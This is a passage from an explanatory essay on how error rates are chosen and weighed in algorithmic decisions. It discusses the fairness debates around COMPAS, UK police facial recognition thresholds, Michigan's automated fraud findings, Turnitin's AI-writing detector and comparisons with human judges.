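| 50% | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 30% |
| 30% | 210 of 300 | 90 of 700 | About 13% |

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect system can't have the same positive predictive value, sensitivity and false-positive rate in both. In Broward County, for example, police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones.

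An operator can choose whether to let false-positive rates, false-negative rates or positive predictive values differ between groups. Chouldechova calculates that equalizing the false-positive rates in Broward County, while keeping positive predictive values equal, would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants whom police later arrested, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the positive predictive values differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

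### Does a higher false-positive rate wrong anyone?

Long thinks that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his view, a fair procedure sets its threshold by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone who might suffer from a mistake. He calculates this threshold with the same formula as Kaplan's rule with all four outcomes. If mistakes are equally harmful for everyone, everyone should face the same threshold.

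Calibration, which means that a given score reflects the same chance of rearrest in every group, is therefore essential. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black ones. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would detain Black defendants on weaker evidence, even though the rule looked the same for all.

To show that false-positive rates are different, Long imagines a teacher grading two sections of a class. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. The second has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are right. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section (10%) and 4 of the 10 in the second (40%).

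Filbert, a student in the second section, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way. If the teacher had graded the first section a little more harshly, Filbert would have good reason to prefer his own section, even though the first section's error rate would still be only 15% (3 of its 20 A papers given a B).

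Equalizing false-positive rates can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If a city gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest to help them avoid it, equalizing the rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

Long accepts different thresholds when the harms differ. He sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify requiring stronger evidence before detaining Black defendants. A high false-positive rate can add to the harm, since each needless detention may do more damage in a community that has already suffered many.

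His argument depends on holding Filbert's paper fixed. Lawmakers choose a rule before anyone has a score. Di Bello and O'Neil (2020) take the lawmakers' perspective in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* and define an innocent defendant's risk as the probability of conviction given innocence, which is a false-positive rate. They argue that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk than other innocent people accused of similarly serious crimes.

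In Di Bello and O'Neil's main example, guilty defendants without a college education are more likely than other guilty defendants to reoffend if a court acquits them. Kaplan's rule could then set a lower standard of evidence for convicting people without a college education, because wrongly acquitting them does more harm. A court could apply this lower standard while caring equally about every defendant, but Di Bello and O'Neil think an innocent person without a college education could still fairly object. This is a powerful objection to setting thresholds by harm alone. Long leaves open whether harm to other people can justify a different threshold for one group.

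In the grading example, if the teacher's mistakes depended only on the grade a paper deserved, A papers would be equally likely to get a B in both sections. They get a B more often in the second section, and the teacher treats identical papers alike, so A papers there must look like B papers more often. Similarly, Black defendants who will stay out of trouble may have records that look more like those of people who won't. If that is partly because police arrest Black people more readily, then how police have treated these defendants is part of the reason they are wrongly flagged more often.

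Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average difference in added time between two groups of people who won't reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap in their false-positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if the rating added one year, Black defendants who won't reoffend would have about two and a half months more added to their sentences, on average, than white defendants who won't reoffend. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explain only part of the gap in false-positive rates. The odds of a wrong high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before she adjusted for these differences, and 1.7 times as high afterwards.

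Long would also want to correct distorted arrest data, because a score that is well calibrated for rearrest may be badly calibrated for reoffending. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in the year she cites. Some people who were not rearrested may therefore have reoffended. Those who had been flagged appear in the figures as false positives when they were really true positives, and those who had not been flagged appear as true negatives when they were really false negatives. Nobody knows how these errors divide by race.

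Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, tried to remove the gaps using data on 300,000 people facing charges. They trained a model only on white offenders, then weighted the data so that Black offenders' records resembled white offenders' records. This eliminated any meaningful difference in error rates. But they acknowledge that the forecasts describe a fairer world, so the forecasts may understate Black offenders' chance of rearrest in the real one. A judge therefore can't treat them as ordinary probabilities of rearrest.

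A large gap in false-positive rates between groups is a good reason to examine the evidence and make the consequences of a flag less severe. It is a weaker reason to set a different threshold for each group, because a judge would then release one person and detain another who was equally likely to reoffend. Better evidence narrows the gap without requiring different thresholds. If sensitivity and positive predictive value both rose from 70% to 95% in the worked example, the false-positive rates would fall to 5% and about 2%, and the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 3.

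### When a system works worse for some people

Innocent people in one group can be flagged more often than those in another even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups are guilty, and a face-matching program catches 90% of the guilty in both. It wrongly flags 1% of innocent people in the first group and 3% in the second, because its developers trained it on too few faces from the second. About 91% of its flags are right in the first group, but only 77% in the second. Long would object to this system too, because a flag is weaker evidence against people in the second group.

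*Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) reports that early facial recognition software recognized Black faces less well, though it has since become much more accurate and less biased. A voice recognition program trained mostly on one accent could have the same problem with other accents. Its developers should collect better data. Until they do, an operator can require a higher score before flagging someone from a group the program recognizes less well, so that a flag is equally strong evidence against everyone.

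Di Bello and O'Neil make a similar recommendation for eyewitness testimony. They cite research finding that a white eyewitness is 56% more likely than a Black one to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. They argue that if jurors know this and give such testimony less weight, the higher rate of misidentification need not lead to a higher risk of wrongful conviction.

Giving evidence less weight protects people only if it changes the decision. If a program wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 innocent people in one group and 3 in 1,000 in another, and courts consider either match strong enough to convict, innocent people in the second group still face three times the risk of being wrongly convicted.

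Leaving information out can also cause errors. If women are less likely to reoffend than men with the same record, a tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. Bambauer and Zarsky note that many scholars now recommend giving models sensitive information when it corrects such errors, although doing so is legally risky in the United States. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that people should not face uneven risks of error because of their protected characteristics, and that using those characteristics may be necessary to even out the risks.

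### Burdens people can't avoid

Equal rates between groups don't guarantee that each person gets a fair deal. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that the right to "be treated as an individual" is really a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law enforcement. Other people's crimes don't weaken a person's claim against extra searches or a longer sentence, even if that person resembles the offenders. She sets three conditions for using a trait to predict crime:

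1. People must be able to control whether they have the trait, and have a realistic chance of avoiding it.
2. They must know that officials use it, and roughly how.
3. Any extra burden they can't avoid must bring larger benefits to the same people who bear it.

The first condition rules out age, sex and race, as well as signs of disadvantage such as a poor education or living in a high-crime neighborhood. Jorgensen therefore thinks most tools for street crime and bail are unacceptable. She is more hopeful about financial crime, which is easier to predict and often has many victims. The people who commit it also tend to have enough money that extra scrutiny is only a nuisance.

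Police might worry that offenders will avoid any trait they know police look for, but Jorgensen argues that this does no harm when the trait is closely connected to the crime. If bomb-makers stop buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertilizer because police watch for it, they will find it harder to make bombs. She accepts that secrecy can help when the connection is weak, but thinks a weak connection is a poor reason to burden innocent people.

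Her first condition harms innocent people too. She cites research in which a simple predictor using only date of birth and the number of previous convictions performed better than COMPAS. Without age, a tool would tend to give a 60-year-old the same score as a 20-year-old with the same record, and more harmless older people would be flagged, which they can't control either. The condition is easier to defend for punishment than for a brief check, where a wrong flag does little harm and better predictions spare many people the trouble.

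Di Bello and O'Neil reach a similar conclusion about trials from their principle of equal risk. In 1992 police in Minneapolis arrested two Hmong brothers, Neng and Lee Vue, after a package of opium arrived at their apartment. A prosecution witness testified that Hmong people, who were 6% of the local population, were involved in 95% of the area's opium smuggling cases. If those figures were right, a Hmong person was about 297 times as likely as anyone else to be smuggling opium. A jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions.

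Di Bello and O'Neil think profile evidence would be unfair even if jurors gave it the right weight. Lawmakers know in advance that it can count only against people who fit the profile, whereas anyone might resemble an offender whom a witness saw, match DNA from a crime scene or have a motive to harm somebody. Allowing profile evidence therefore raises the risk of wrongful conviction only for an identifiable group of innocent people.

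It is harder to decide whether courts should allow profile evidence that helps defendants. If a court lets graduates use their degrees as evidence of innocence, innocent people without degrees face a higher risk of conviction than innocent graduates do. Di Bello and O'Neil accept that this is unfair but would probably allow the evidence, because a ban would expose more innocent graduates to conviction without protecting anyone.

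Some incriminating profiles probably are weak evidence that someone committed a specific crime, so excluding them will occasionally let a guilty person go. That seems acceptable in a criminal trial, where the court is deciding whether to blame someone. Di Bello and colleagues later argued that a profile is no evidence at all of a specific crime, in which case excluding it would lose nothing. Di Bello and O'Neil limit their argument for excluding profiles to criminal trials, so it doesn't settle whether a benefits agency may use a profile to choose whose payslips to check.

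### The same person every time

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten. Together, the employers will make 1,000 wrongful rejections. If their mistakes are unrelated, almost everyone will get several offers, and the chance that all ten wrongly reject a particular applicant is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten use the same screening program and give it the same information, they will all reject the same 100 people. The error rate is 10% in both cases, and it could be the same for every race and sex.

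Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision normally wrongs nobody, but that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when the same algorithm shuts someone out of many opportunities. The same can happen when institutions use different algorithms built on the same data, so switching vendors may do little for the 100 applicants. Creel and Hellman would make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness.

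Randomness will let some less suitable applicants take the place of better ones. The harm should be small among people close to the threshold, whom the program can barely tell apart. There may be only one agency to apply to for a government benefit, and a model that makes a mistake about a claimant's circumstances may repeat it with every new claim. Randomness would help here too, but the agency could do better by recording that it has already checked the claimant and found nothing wrong.

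### Accuracy, equality and privacy

The most equal way to share the risk of a check is to choose people at random. Bambauer and Zarsky recommend asking, before choosing an algorithm, whether a decision needs to distinguish between people at all. But random selection can burden many more people than selection by a model. If 1% of requests for Universal Credit advances were fraudulent, finding 100 frauds at random would take about 10,000 checks and delay 9,900 honest claimants. DWP's model, which finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection, would need about 3,450 checks and delay 3,350 honest claimants.

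When a decision does need to distinguish between people, Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether a defendant would be dangerous if released:

| Tool | Accuracy | Equality | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fairly high | Overstates risk more often for Black and male defendants | Uses less personal data |
| B | Slightly lower for every group | No bias in errors by race or sex | Uses less personal data |
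| C | As high as A | As equal as B | Uses more sensitive personal data |

They count all three qualities as parts of fairness, so critics can call any of the tools unfair. Unless the law sets priorities, they would accept almost any choice the court had thought through, if the tool wasn't needlessly bad in any respect. They also want the court to compare each tool with how judges decide without one, since judges make biased and inaccurate decisions too.

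This advice is useful to an official who has to choose, but choosing carefully doesn't make the choice fair to the people it harms. If tool B wrongly flags more people than tool A in every group, its equality benefits none of them. If it wrongly flags fewer Black defendants and slightly more white ones, there is a good argument for using it. Tool C takes some privacy from everyone, including the families and acquaintances whose data it may use, but mainly benefits the people whom tool A would have wrongly flagged. The court needs to know how many people are in each position, and what a wrong flag would do to them, before it can defend its choice to any of them.

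## How have error rates been chosen for systems in use?

Bambauer and Zarsky's imaginary court knows what errors all three tools make before it picks one. Operators of real systems rarely start with that much information, and some have settled on an error rate without knowing it. British police had better information than most, because a laboratory measured the errors their face-matching software made at several thresholds before police chiefs had to choose a threshold.

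### Searching a police database for a face

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's account of the laboratory's tests, *Summary* (2025). The software scores each stored photograph by its likeness to the suspect and can limit its results to those above a threshold. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any convincing match to the investigating officer.

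The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and police cadets. The laboratory used a database of about 180,000 photographs, nearly all real custody pictures. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. Any match for someone who is not in the database is a mistake, so the false-positive rate in this test is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned somebody. Such a mistake endangers a stranger in the database who looks like the person being searched for.

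| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who aren't. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds 55 more of the right people and adds two false results. Lowering it to 0.80 finds another 16 but adds 25 false results, and lowering it to 0.75 finds only five more and adds 104. If these rates held in real searches, a threshold below 0.80 would make sense only if missing a suspect were more than 20 times as bad as returning a stranger's face.

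Real searches differ from the test in two ways. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, while a still from a security camera may be blurred or badly lit. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so a lookalike is much more likely to turn up. The test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches at 0.90, but the true rate could still be almost 0.1%, or higher because the laboratory searched for the same few hundred people repeatedly.

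The overall rate also depends on whose pictures police search for. The laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, about 34% of searches for people not in the database would return someone else if police searched equally often for men and women from each ethnic group. If the mix matched the people police arrest, most of whom are white men, the figure would be 13%.

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrinks the gap between the false-positive rates for Black and white subjects from 39 percentage points to about five. But it also increases the ratio between the two rates, from about four to more than 100. A police force that considered only the ratio would choose 0.70 and get more false positives in every group.

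Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey describe the response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic had stopped producing leads. The council reversed its decision the following month.

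Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, defended the reversal in a statement quoted by DESIblitz. She said the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. That is a legitimate reason, because a missed match may leave a violent offender free, while a false match takes an operator a few minutes to rule out if the checks work.

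At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a result. That doesn't measure what the public lost, because some of those results would have been the right person and others would have been strangers. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the correct matches, whereas police lost three-quarters of their results. Perhaps most of the missing results were strangers, in which case the higher threshold was working as intended. Or perhaps real pictures score so much lower than the volunteers' photographs that police were losing genuine suspects too.

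Police chiefs knew how many leads they had lost, but they could not tell how many of those leads were any good without checking some of them. The council could have done this by following up a sample of the results that only the lower threshold returned. Wilding and Boffey mention no such check.

The case for the lower threshold therefore depends on how well people check the results. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found operators uploading pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports the inspectors' finding that police ran 291,341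 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The inspectors may have counted differently from the council, but the 74% figure does not suggest that police had returned to the stricter setting.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey the threshold. The Home Office did disclose that at the "operational setting" the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the racial differences are large.

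The Home Office did not publish the laboratory's final report until December 2025. Ministers knew of the bias by October 2024 and had the report in April 2025, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, heard about the bias only the week before publication, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

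The Home Office has also bought a different algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in laboratory tests the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and gave no matches for people who weren't, for every group, across a range of thresholds. If it does nearly as well on real pictures, police will face a much smaller trade-off between leads and fairness. In 2024 they had only the old software, but they could have kept the higher threshold until the replacement was ready.

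### One false alert per thousand faces

Live facial recognition cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The innocent people at risk of a false match are the many passers-by.

Britain has a published limit for this use. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, part of the national guidance for police, advises that in most scenarios no more than 1 in 1,000 people who pass the camera should trigger a false alert. The guidance bases this figure on "operational experience to date". It also warns forces against trying too hard to catch everyone on the watchlist, because they might get more false alerts than officers can handle. The limit therefore reflects what the technology had achieved and what officers could handle, and nobody seems to have derived it from the harm of stopping an innocent person.

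London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in 2025 and had 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That is about 1 false alert per 250,000 faces. The national limit would have allowed roughly 3,000 false alerts for the same number of scans.

The difference matters because few passers-by are on a watchlist. Suppose 1,000 of the 3 million were on one, and the system spotted 900 of them. With 12 false alerts, almost 99% of alerts would be right. With 3,000, only 23% would be right, and officers acting on the alerts would mostly stop the wrong people while fully complying with the guidance.

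The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate for live facial recognition is 1/250 of its limit, so the limit has no effect on the force's decisions. The force could lower its threshold a long way, stop hundreds more innocent people a year and still be within the limit. Earlier laboratory tests had already suggested that the limit was loose. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that they implied about 1 false alert in 6,000 faces at the default threshold, which would have meant 500 in 3 million. The force would also have met a limit of 1 in 100,000, which would have allowed 30.

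Results elsewhere suggest that London's figures are not a fluke. Police in Western Australia scanned 1.38 million faces in a five-month trial and reported nine incorrect alerts, or about 1 per 150,000 faces. However, Bot Mutiny notes that a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

Essex Police chose its threshold more openly. It commissioned two studies of its software, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge study found that the software was significantly better at recognizing Black men on the watchlist than anyone else on it, and the force stopped using the system until the second study arrived. The laboratory found no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 or 65. (These scores come from different software, so they aren't comparable with the 0.80 above.)

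According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, then told the force that he saw no case for a threshold above 55, because the system would miss offenders who threaten the public. Lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people, but he thought this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms. The force chose 55.

The two percentages are probably shares of very different groups, so although 1.7 is more than seven times 0.23, that doesn't show the lower threshold is better. Essex Police doesn't explain what the 0.23% is a share of. If it is a share of everyone who walks past, then in a crowd of 100,000 that includes 30 people on the watchlist, a threshold of 51 would find on average 0.5 more of those 30 and produce about 230 more false alarms, which would break the national limit of 100. In that case, Taylor's advice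 looks clearly right, and a much lower threshold would be very hard to defend.

The Home Office's *Summary* leaves out the threshold for database searches, but another government release, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a threshold of 0.64 for each use of live cameras at the port of Holyhead. Over three days in November, the cameras scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. The High Court ruled in 2026 that London's use of live cameras was lawful. The government plans a new law on the technology, described in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). For now, the 1-in-1,000 figure is guidance, though Essex Police calls it a national requirement.

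### Eight false alarms for one missed offender

In these police cases, someone built the software first and asked about the threshold afterwards. Richard Berk, the statistician who tried with Arun Kuchibhotla to even out error rates between Black and white offenders, asks about the harms of errors first. When he and his colleagues build a model to predict who will commit a violent crime, they begin by asking the officials who will use it how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one violent offender. In one case, the officials said eight.

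They then build that answer into the model in three steps:

1. They train the model so that missing a violent offender counts for more than a false alarm. One way is to give it a larger share of examples of violent offenders than there are in the population.
2. They test it on people whose records it has not seen, and count the mistakes of each kind.
3. If there are too few or too many false alarms for each missed offender, they change the weights and train it again until the ratio is close to eight.

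The ratio matters because violent reoffending is rare. A model that treats both mistakes equally can do well by predicting that almost nobody will be violent. An eight-to-one ratio gives the rare cases more weight. If correct decisions count as neither good nor bad, Kaplan's rule converts the officials' ratio into a probability threshold of 1 in 9, or 11%.

DeKay's argument about Blackstone's ratio points to a flaw in this method. Officials who say that one missed offender is as bad as eight false alarms are comparing harms, but Berk's test compares numbers of mistakes. The right threshold for those harms won't necessarily produce eight false alarms for each miss.

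For example, suppose a model gives 200 people a 40% chance of violence, 300 people a 15% chance and 500 people a 4% chance, and that these probabilities are well calibrated. An 11% threshold flags the first two groups. Of those 500 people, 375 would not be violent, and the model misses 20 people who would be, so there are about 19 false alarms for each miss. To lower this ratio to eight, the model would have to stop flagging about 105 of the people with a 15% chance. This would avoid about 89 false alarms but add about 16 misses. The officials consider one miss as bad as eight false alarms, so 16 more misses are as bad as about 128 false alarms, and matching the ratio makes the overall result worse.

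An analyst can easily fix this by applying the 11% threshold to well-calibrated probabilities and accepting whatever counts result. It is harder to decide who should choose the ratio. Officials get the blame if someone they release kills a person, but they seldom hear from harmless people whom they supervised too closely. The right ratio also depends on what a flag leads to. Eight false alarms may be acceptable if each one means an extra meeting with a probation officer, but probably not if each means months in jail. A court that uses the model for bail decisions also adopts the ratio built into it.

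Still, anyone who disagrees with the number eight can see it and argue for three. Users of most risk scores have no such number to dispute. COMPAS ranks each person against a comparison group and labels scores of 8 to 10 out of 10 "high". The label reflects how many people in that group had lower scores and involves no judgment about how bad either mistake is. The same share of the group would therefore be labeled high whether violent crime was common or rare.

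The mistakes still occur in some ratio. In ProPublica's figures for Broward County, which counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, there were about 1.5 false alarms for each missed reoffender among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. Neither figure measures how the harms compare, for the reason DeKay gives, but an official who had asked for a ratio of eight would at least have noticed that both were far from it. The validation reports that officials rely on often don't help. Some of those Russell examined covered neither false positives nor false negatives, so an official could read one in full and still not know how many harmless young people the tool would label dangerous.

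### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported, and for nearly two years it could find people guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount and 12% interest, and collect it from wages and tax refunds.

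The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these purely automated fraud findings and reversed 20,965, or 93%. A fuller review put the error rate at 85% for about 40,000 automated findings and 44% for findings in which staff had played some part.

These percentages put the system's positive predictive value at about 7% in the first review. Its false-positive rate may still have been quite low, but the people it accused faced a penalty based on a probability far below the 42% that American judges, on average, associated with a brief police stop.

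Two design decisions explain much of the result. One was to let the system spread wages, which employers reported by the quarter, evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight when they truthfully claimed to have no work. People who claim unemployment benefit commonly lose their jobs partway through a quarter, so the method produced false discrepancies among the people the agency served.

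The other decision was to treat a discrepancy as fraud if the claimant didn't answer a questionnaire about it within ten days. The system often sent the questionnaire to an online account that the claimant had stopped using. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a missing reply is very weak evidence of that, because honest people who had found work and stopped logging in would fail to answer just as dishonest ones would.

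When the agency decided that an unexplained discrepancy was enough for a finding of fraud, it determined the error rate just as a numerical threshold would have, although nobody there chose to be wrong in 93% of its fraud findings. With about 14 wrong findings for each right one, the system could have done more good than harm only if missing a fraudster were at least 14 times as bad as penalizing an honest claimant. That ratio seems hard to defend in public, since the penalty could be several times the sum in dispute.

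Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015, refunded many claimants and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its "robodebt" scheme, which averaged people's annual income across fortnights and demanded repayment of benefits that many of them had been entitled to. In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of an earlier settlement.

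### A 1% promise to universities

In April 2023, Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added a detector that estimates how much of a student's essay was written by AI. Turnitin told universities that, of documents written entirely by people, the detector would wrongly judge fewer than 1% to be at least one-fifth AI-written. To keep false positives that low, Turnitin accepted that the detector would miss about 15% of AI-written text.

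The company chose this trade-off explicitly, and it rightly put avoiding false accusations ahead of catching every AI-written essay. But it made the choice on behalf of universities with very different students and rules, and many teachers took 1% to mean that a flagged student was 99% likely to have cheated. If the detector does flag 1% of honest essays and 85% of AI-written ones, about 96% of flags are correct when a fifth of essays are AI-written, but only about 46% are correct when 1 in 100 is AI-written.

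Students also hand in many essays. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated, someone who writes 40 honest essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The mistakes are probably related, since a detector that flags a student's style once will tend to flag it again. In that case the detector flags fewer honest students, but it flags those students repeatedly, which makes them look like habitual cheats.

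An error rate measured on one group of writers may not hold for another. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven AI-writing detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of these essays AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

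Vanderbilt University calculated what the promised 1% rate of false flags would mean for its own students. It had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, so about 750 could have been falsely flagged that year. That figure is slightly too high, because some of the papers would have been written by AI. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in August 2023. Few universities seem to have made even a simple estimate like Vanderbilt's before turning the detector on.

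Australian Catholic University kept using Turnitin's detector for longer, until March 2025. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded almost 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students waited months to be cleared.

Not every referral came from the detector, and some students whose cases the university dismissed may have cheated. But a quarter of accusations could fail even with a false-positive rate of 1%. With the figures above, this would happen if about 3% of essays were AI-written. The company could keep its promise, and a university that treated each flag as proof would still punish one innocent student for every three guilty ones.

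### Explicit, implicit and secret choices

| System | Who chose | Main grounds | Was the choice public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police database searches | Police chiefs | Number of leads | No, the threshold is still secret |
| National limit for live cameras | College of Policing | Past performance | Yes |
| Live cameras in Essex | Essex Police, with scientific advice | Extra matches against extra false alarms | Yes |
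| Berk's risk models | Officials who use the model | How bad each mistake is | Yes, when Berk and colleagues publish the ratio |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Nobody, openly | None stated | No, it followed from the design |
| Turnitin's detector | The company | Few false accusations | Yes, but not how it would work out at each university |

Only Berk's method starts with how bad each mistake would be, as Kaplan's rule requires. The choice in Essex comes closest among the others, because the scientific adviser weighed the extra matches against the extra false alarms, but he gave no reason for the weights. In both cases the published figures are detailed enough for an outsider to find a weakness, such as the confusion between counts and harms or the undefined 0.23%.

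A published error limit isn't necessarily strict or informative. London's police could have 250 times as many false alerts without exceeding their limit of 1 in 1,000. Turnitin's 1% limit does constrain the company, but a university can't work out from it alone how many of its accusations will be wrong.

The police chiefs' decision in 2024 may have been defensible, but they made it in private, so nobody outside could ask how many of the lost leads had been worth having. Secrecy is also harder to justify here than for a fraud model, where publishing the threshold might help fraudsters stay below it. Knowing that the threshold is 0.80 would barely help a burglar, because he can't control how closely a camera's picture of him resembles his custody photograph except by covering his face, which would help him at any threshold. Essex Police, for example, still makes arrests even though it publishes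 its threshold.

Michigan's choice was the worst of these and would have been the easiest to catch. If the agency's staff had checked 20 randomly chosen automatic findings by hand before sending any letters, they would probably have found about 19 wrong. They could have done this without a theory of how to weigh honest claimants against fraudsters.

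## What difference do human error rates and human review make?

Michigan's fraud findings were wrong 44% of the time even when staff helped make them. People also make many mistakes without software, so supporters of automated decisions often argue that a system is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

### How often people are wrong

Nobody knows how often criminal courts convict innocent people, but researchers have a reasonable estimate for death sentences in the United States. While a prisoner faces execution, lawyers, judges and governors keep looking for mistakes. Most of these prisoners eventually move to a life sentence, after which exonerations become much rarer. Adjusting for this drop, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that at least 4.1% of people sentenced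 to death would have been exonerated if all of them had stayed on death row indefinitely. They consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent.

The fair comparison for that figure is the share of a system's flags that are wrong, which was 91% in the million-person example. A software company could easily misuse the figure by comparing it with its system's false-positive rate instead. National Geographic notes that death sentences make up less than 0.1% of prison sentences and get far more scrutiny than most, so the error rate for burglary convictions could be quite different.

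*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how consistently 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, chose between releasing people on a personal bond and requiring cash bail, using about 22,000 decisions. Rulings on similar cases matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

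If each case has one right answer, at least one of two magistrates who disagree must be wrong. Disagreement in 45% of cases would mean that magistrates are wrong at least 22.5% of the time on average. The true figure could be lower, because the cases were similar but not identical, and some differences may have mattered. It could also be higher, because magistrates who agree may both be wrong.

A model treats identical records alike, and it may also predict better than a person. Manchanda and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others, which found that simple models could predict missed court dates better than New York judges did, while jailing fewer people and reducing racial disparities. If those results hold up in use, a city that rejects such a model because it sometimes makes mistakes will jail more people who would have returned to court.

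### When making fewer mistakes isn't enough

A program can make fewer mistakes than officials and still do more harm, if more of its mistakes penalize innocent people. Automation also changes how many people an agency checks. Suppose investigators have time to look into only 2,000 innocent people a year and wrongly suspect 5% of them, or about 100 people. A program that screens a million innocent people and is wrong about only 1% of them will wrongly flag 10,000. The program may also catch many more guilty people, which could justify the extra flags, but knowing the investigators' error rate isn't enough to decide whether it does.

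Some searches have no human error rate for comparison because people could never have done them. FACES, a face-matching system run by a Florida sheriff's office, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs, and at least 196 police agencies could search it, according to *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The complaint was filed in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a Fort Myers crab fisherman whom police arrested for a crime committed more than 300 miles away, in a town he says he had never visited. Without the software, detectives might have suspected the wrong man, but they would have had no reason to suspect Dillon.

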